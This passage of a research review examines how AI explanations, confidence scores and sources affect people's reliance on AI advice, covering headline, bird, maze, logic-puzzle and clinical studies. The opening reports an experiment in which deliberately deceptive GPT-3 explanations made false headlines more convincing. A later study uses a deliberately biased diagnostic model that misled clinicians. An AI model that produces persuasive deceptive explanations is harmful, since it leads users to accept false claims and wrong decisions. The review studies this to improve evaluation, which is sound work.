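People noticed some of the faulty reasoning. For false headlines, explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were 0.35 points less convincing than explanations that did. For true headlines, the difference was similar (0.31 points) but not statistically reliable. Checking the logic doesn't help if the argument is valid but its premises are false, since a reader has to know something about the subject to notice that. But people who considered themselves knowledgeable found deceptive explanations of false headlines slightly more convincing than other people did.

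The researchers generated several explanations for each headline and kept the most coherent ones. The results therefore indicate what carefully selected explanations can do, not how often people encounter convincing falsehoods in ordinary use. However, current language models write much better than GPT-3. Anyone who repeats the experiment should tell participants afterwards that some of the feedback was deceptive, as Danry and colleagues did.

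### Explanations that don't match the advice

An incorrect explanation can lead people to reject correct advice. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied this with 136 people who identified birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Each person saw 12 birds, three for each combination of correct or incorrect advice and correct or incorrect explanation. The explanation was either a written description or three photographs of supposedly similar birds.

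An explanation counted as correct if it matched the species the AI had named, even if the AI had named the wrong one. For example, a description that gave the cerulean warbler a grey head was incorrect because that species doesn't have one. A correct explanation could still be unfaithful, because it could match the species perfectly and have nothing to do with how the model identified the bird.

The 83 participants with more knowledge of birds were sometimes right at first when the AI was wrong. In those cases, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% if they did. They seem to have given up right answers because they saw three consistent photographs of the wrong species. The other participants accepted useful corrections 26 percentage points more often when the photographs matched than when they didn't. Across the whole study, correct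 explanations made people more likely to accept useful corrections and less likely to resist harmful ones, which is the pattern an evaluator would expect from persuasion.

Errors in the written descriptions had much less effect. Among the less knowledgeable participants, the difference in accepted corrections was only three points. A photograph of an obviously different bird is probably easier to notice than one wrong detail in a sentence. Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that people may need more expertise to use the photographs, because they have to identify the birds in the examples as well as the one they are asked about.

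The design limits how far these results apply. Because each combination was equally common, a mismatch between advice and explanation did not indicate whether the advice was right. In a real system, mismatches might be more common when the model is wrong, and noticing them would then be useful. Before testing users, an evaluator should sample the model's answers, count how often the explanation matches the answer when the answer is right and when it is wrong, and choose test cases in the same proportions.

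## When explanations have improved decisions

Many studies of AI advice apply a demanding standard called complementary performance, in which a person and a model together decide better than either does alone. If a loan officer and a model together do worse than the model alone, the bank would get more decisions right by letting the model decide, although it may have legal or ethical reasons to keep a person involved.

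In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that explanations had improved accuracy in earlier studies only when the model alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the two together. Accepting more of the model's advice usually helps then, so they used a model about as accurate as their participants, on three datasets. The person and model together were more accurate than either alone, but explanations didn't increase this gain. They made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether it was right or wrong.

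### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments used different scores, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

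The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents search for new experiments, read them and update the analysis. Its October 2026 results, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), cover only generative AI and include almost none of the earlier experiments.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
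| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The second result for generative AI comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't test the AI by itself. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong.

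In the 2024 analysis, pairs of a person and an AI beat both members when the person was stronger (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. Matching the better member is also easier for a stronger person, who can ignore the AI, than for a weaker one, who has to accept nearly all of its answers.

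Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give this line of work less priority. The result doesn't justify that suggestion, because the analysis compared experiments that differed in many other ways, and the average effect could be near zero because some explanations helped and others did harm.

In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). This was one of many exploratory comparisons, and explanations that merely persuade people to follow the AI would produce the same pattern whenever the AI performs better than the person. An advantage over whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI, would be more convincing, but Vaccaro and colleagues don't report one.

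### Explanations combined with feedback

People might use explanations better if they could learn which ones to believe, but in most experiments they can't. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the papers had conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case.

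The researchers then compared results with and without this feedback. The values are again Hedges' g against the better of the two alone, with plausible ranges in brackets.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Results with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results than the person or the AI, whichever was better, achieved alone. For explanations with feedback, the estimate is positive, but it comes from only 24 results and the range includes zero. Feedback made no detectable difference when the AI gave no explanation. This fits the idea that explanations help people only if they also see when the model succeeds and fails.

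No experiment in the set assigned only some people to receive feedback, so the papers with feedback may have had easier tasks or better explanations. Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 other features of the experiments, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. That is reassuring, but there were too few papers to adjust for several features at once. A direct test would randomise both feedback and explanations, then compare decisions in the last third of the cases, after people have had time to learn.

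Feedback is also hard to provide in real workplaces. A bank waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could train loan officers on past applications with known outcomes, but these would include only applicants it approved.

### Whether people can check the answer, and whether they bother

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help when they make the answer easy to verify. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan because the salary on the application is higher than on the payslip. The loan officer can check this in seconds by opening the payslip. A chart showing that income counted for 40% of the decision may be faithful to the model, but she can't use it to work out whether refusal is right.

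According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Vasconcelos and co-authors argue that people weigh the time and thought that checking takes against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. On this view, over-reliance is a choice, and people will check more if checking becomes easier or mistakes have worse consequences. Vasconcelos and co-authors tested this in five studies using mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more often when good performance paid better.

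A maze is close to an ideal case for explanations because following a drawn route takes much less effort than finding one, and anyone can see whether the route crosses a wall. Few decisions in a bank or a hospital are this easy to check. The maze studies are therefore better evidence that people respond to effort and reward than that explanations usually make checking easy.

A simplified rule can combine the two accounts. Checking is worth the effort if:

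p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the loss from accepting wrong advice, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose the model is wrong 10% of the time and each error she accepts gives the officer an hour of extra work. Reading the whole file takes ten minutes and reveals half of the errors, so it saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 minutes, less than the time it takes. If an explanation directs her to the payslip and she can find the same errors there in one minute, checking is worthwhile. If the explanation takes a minute to read but reveals only a tenth of the errors, it saves 0.6 minutes, and she would do better to skip it. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time, even the payslip check would take longer than it saved.

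The accounts differ about what higher pay would achieve. If the bank pays officers more for right decisions, L rises, and Vasconcelos and co-authors would expect officers to check more. On Fok and Weld's account, the extra checking helps only if the explanation makes errors visible. An evaluator could test this by varying both how much people are paid and whether the explanation lets them verify the answer. If decisions improve only when people have both high pay and a checkable explanation, each account describes a necessary condition.

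The study of explanation styles gives some reason to doubt that easier explanations reduce over-reliance. Among its 274 participants, examples increased reliance on wrong advice even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret. No style reliably improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. An explanation can be easy to understand without making the answer easy to check. Fok and Weld's account allows for this difference, but a version of the effort account based only on ease of reading does not.

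An explanation can also change how likely people think an error is. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI's advice and gave some of them explanations. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer cases in which people gave up a right answer for a wrong one. But seeing the system as transparent was also associated with more trust in its competence and a tendency to hold it responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more of these mistakes. In the rule above, the officer's estimate of p falls although the model is no more accurate, so she checks less. The researchers randomised only the explanations, so the links from transparency to trust and from trust to mistakes are correlations. They didn't find comparable effects when the advice was right.

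Another approach is to require people to think before they see the AI's advice, as Buçinca and co-authors did in 2021. This reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but users gave worse ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Making people think can overcome a reluctance to check the answer, but it doesn't give them a new way to tell whether the answer is right. Evaluators should also measure how much correct advice people reject, since radiologists and people matching faces rejected more of it when they had to answer before seeing it.

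### Sources and contradictions in a language model's answers

Language models usually add supporting details to their answers. A user may be able to check these details even if they have little to do with how the model produced the answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when the answers contradicted themselves. The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. Theta's answer was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

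Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources raised reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and lowered reliance on wrong ones. Both explanations and sources made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so confidence didn't indicate which one reduced reliance on wrong answers.

The result for sources supports Fok and Weld, because a link gives people a way to check the answer. But it comes from one experiment, and the benefit depends on people opening the links. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of search with language models in which people rarely opened them. They also cite an evaluation of popular AI search engines that found many inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in the answers. A link to a page that doesn't support the answer could still make the answer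 look well founded.

Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Contradictions are easy to use because readers need only the text in front of them. But the contradictions occurred naturally, in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so something else about those three questions could have made people doubtful. An earlier, smaller study by Si and co-authors, with 16 people per group, also found that explanations increase over-reliance and that contradictions can reduce it, which makes both results more credible.

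Contradictions in an explanation are a useful warning only if they are more common when the answer is wrong. A developer who plans to highlight them should measure how often they appear with right and wrong answers, and repeat the measurement for each new model, since a model that writes more coherently could be wrong without contradicting itself.

### Confidence scores as an alternative

A model can give a confidence score instead of reasons. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the advice given with 80% confidence is right. The officer can then spend her time on cases with low scores, without having to interpret an explanation.

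*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The researchers called its confidence well calibrated on the eight puzzles where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and badly calibrated on the seven where it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five had medium confidence.

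The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the well-calibrated puzzles and by only two on the badly calibrated ones. People tended to follow wrong answers that came with high confidence and to reject right answers that came with low confidence.

This is good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but it doesn't show that a bank would gain 20 points by calibrating its model. Calibration normally describes a whole set of predictions. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on a fifth of the cases where it has 80% confidence, and Fregosi and colleagues would have counted those cases as badly calibrated. They compared cases where the label matched whether the advice was right with cases where it didn't. Rejecting wrong advice could hardly raise anyone's accuracy, since it only preserved their first answer, so nearly all of the 20-point gain must have come from correct advice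 labeled with high confidence.

Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may also have affected the result. Nobody in the study saw explanations or advice without a confidence label, so it can't show whether explanations or confidence labels work better. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no more reliable difference than explaining its advice. An evaluator who wants to compare the two needs four groups: advice alone, advice with confidence, advice with an explanation, and advice with both. She should take the confidence scores from the real model and check their calibration on the kinds of case users will see.

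### Studies with clinicians

Professionals may know enough to judge an explanation that a member of the public would have to accept without checking. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians in the United States assessed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. After two cases without AI, each clinician saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

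Two smaller studies showed clinicians images first without AI, then with a model's predictions, and then with both predictions and explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans and the explanations were heatmaps. In the other, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanation for each of the model's estimates showed parts of similar images from its training data.

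| Study | No AI | Predictions | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model: accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model: accuracy | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans: accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of fetus: average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

With three kinds of image, predictions from an unbiased model helped, and explanations came with a further improvement too small to distinguish from chance. Since this improvement appeared with all three, explanations may have a small benefit. In the two smaller studies, practice could also explain the further improvement, because the explanations always came last.

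The biased model is the more important test, because explanations are supposed to help people catch errors. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who recognised this could have ignored the prediction and returned to about 73% accuracy by using her own judgement, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. This is hard to reconcile with the verification account, because these clinicians had the medical knowledge to reject such a reason. They may not have looked closely, or may not have realised that a highlighted area showed what the model had used.

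Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations didn't reduce the harm, but their data are also consistent with a substantial reduction. The estimated benefit was 2.3 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2. A gain of 7.2 would have offset more than half of the harm. The results do rule out the possibility that such explanations fully protect clinicians from a biased model.

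*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. The review also identifies 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do, but three of those found signs of over-reliance or related biases. Because the results are mixed, a hospital can't assume that an explanation that worked for one diagnosis will work for another.

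### Differences between people

Explanations can also affect people in opposite ways, which an average can hide. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, clinicians' average agreement with the model barely changed, from 70% of images without explanations to 73% with them. But one clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, another's fell from 97% to 69%, and two agreed with the model on every image in both conditions. Some clinicians made larger errors once they had explanations.

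The clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more (the correlation between finding them helpful and the change in error was −0.74). In most earlier findings, by contrast, people's ratings of explanations were a poor guide to their performance. With only ten clinicians, the strength of the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. To find out, a hospital would have to try the explanations with its own staff and look at each person's results.

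The setting also made it hard for explanations to show much benefit. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so clinicians would have done better on average by copying it than they did with explanations. Sonographers normally measure the fetus and had no training in estimating its age by eye. Explanations might be more useful to people whose own judgement can add something to the model's.

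*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) compared experts and laypeople, though on different tasks. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology judged photographs of skin conditions, and 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack. The study used concept bottleneck models, which first detect features that people have named and then base the answer on those features alone. Users see the detected features and, in some versions, can change them with sliders to see how the answer changes.

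Furby and colleagues report that using the sliders lowered experts' agreement with the model and raised laypeople's. Much of that contrast arises because their main figure also counts agreement with any answer the model gave after someone moved a slider, which gives people who used the sliders more chances to match. Laypeople agreed with the model's first answer 77% of the time whether or not they used a slider. Experts agreed with it 66% of the time when they used one and 82% when they didn't.

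The experts also chose when to use the sliders, and may have used them on images where they already doubted the model. The researchers suggest that the sliders helped experts calibrate their trust, because 66% is close to the model's accuracy of 70% on these images. But someone could agree with 70% of a model's answers, including the wrong ones. The experts were right 79% of the time on average if they had used the sliders and 78% if they hadn't. The study had no group of experts without explanations, so it can't show what the explanations added for them.

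Blackjack players who saw the detected features but had no sliders were more accurate on average than players who saw no explanations. With the more accurate of two models, their average accuracy was 91.0%, compared with 84.6% without explanations. With the less accurate model, it was 81.4%, compared with 78.1%. The features were facts such as the total value of the player's cards, which anyone can check by looking at the table, so this is the kind of task where Fok and Weld would expect an explanation to help. But the evidence is weak, because each group had about 13 people and the result passed the usual threshold (p = 0.042) only because the researchers tested for an improvement rather than for a difference in either direction. The experiment needs repeating with more players, and with a task in which checking the features takes some expertise.
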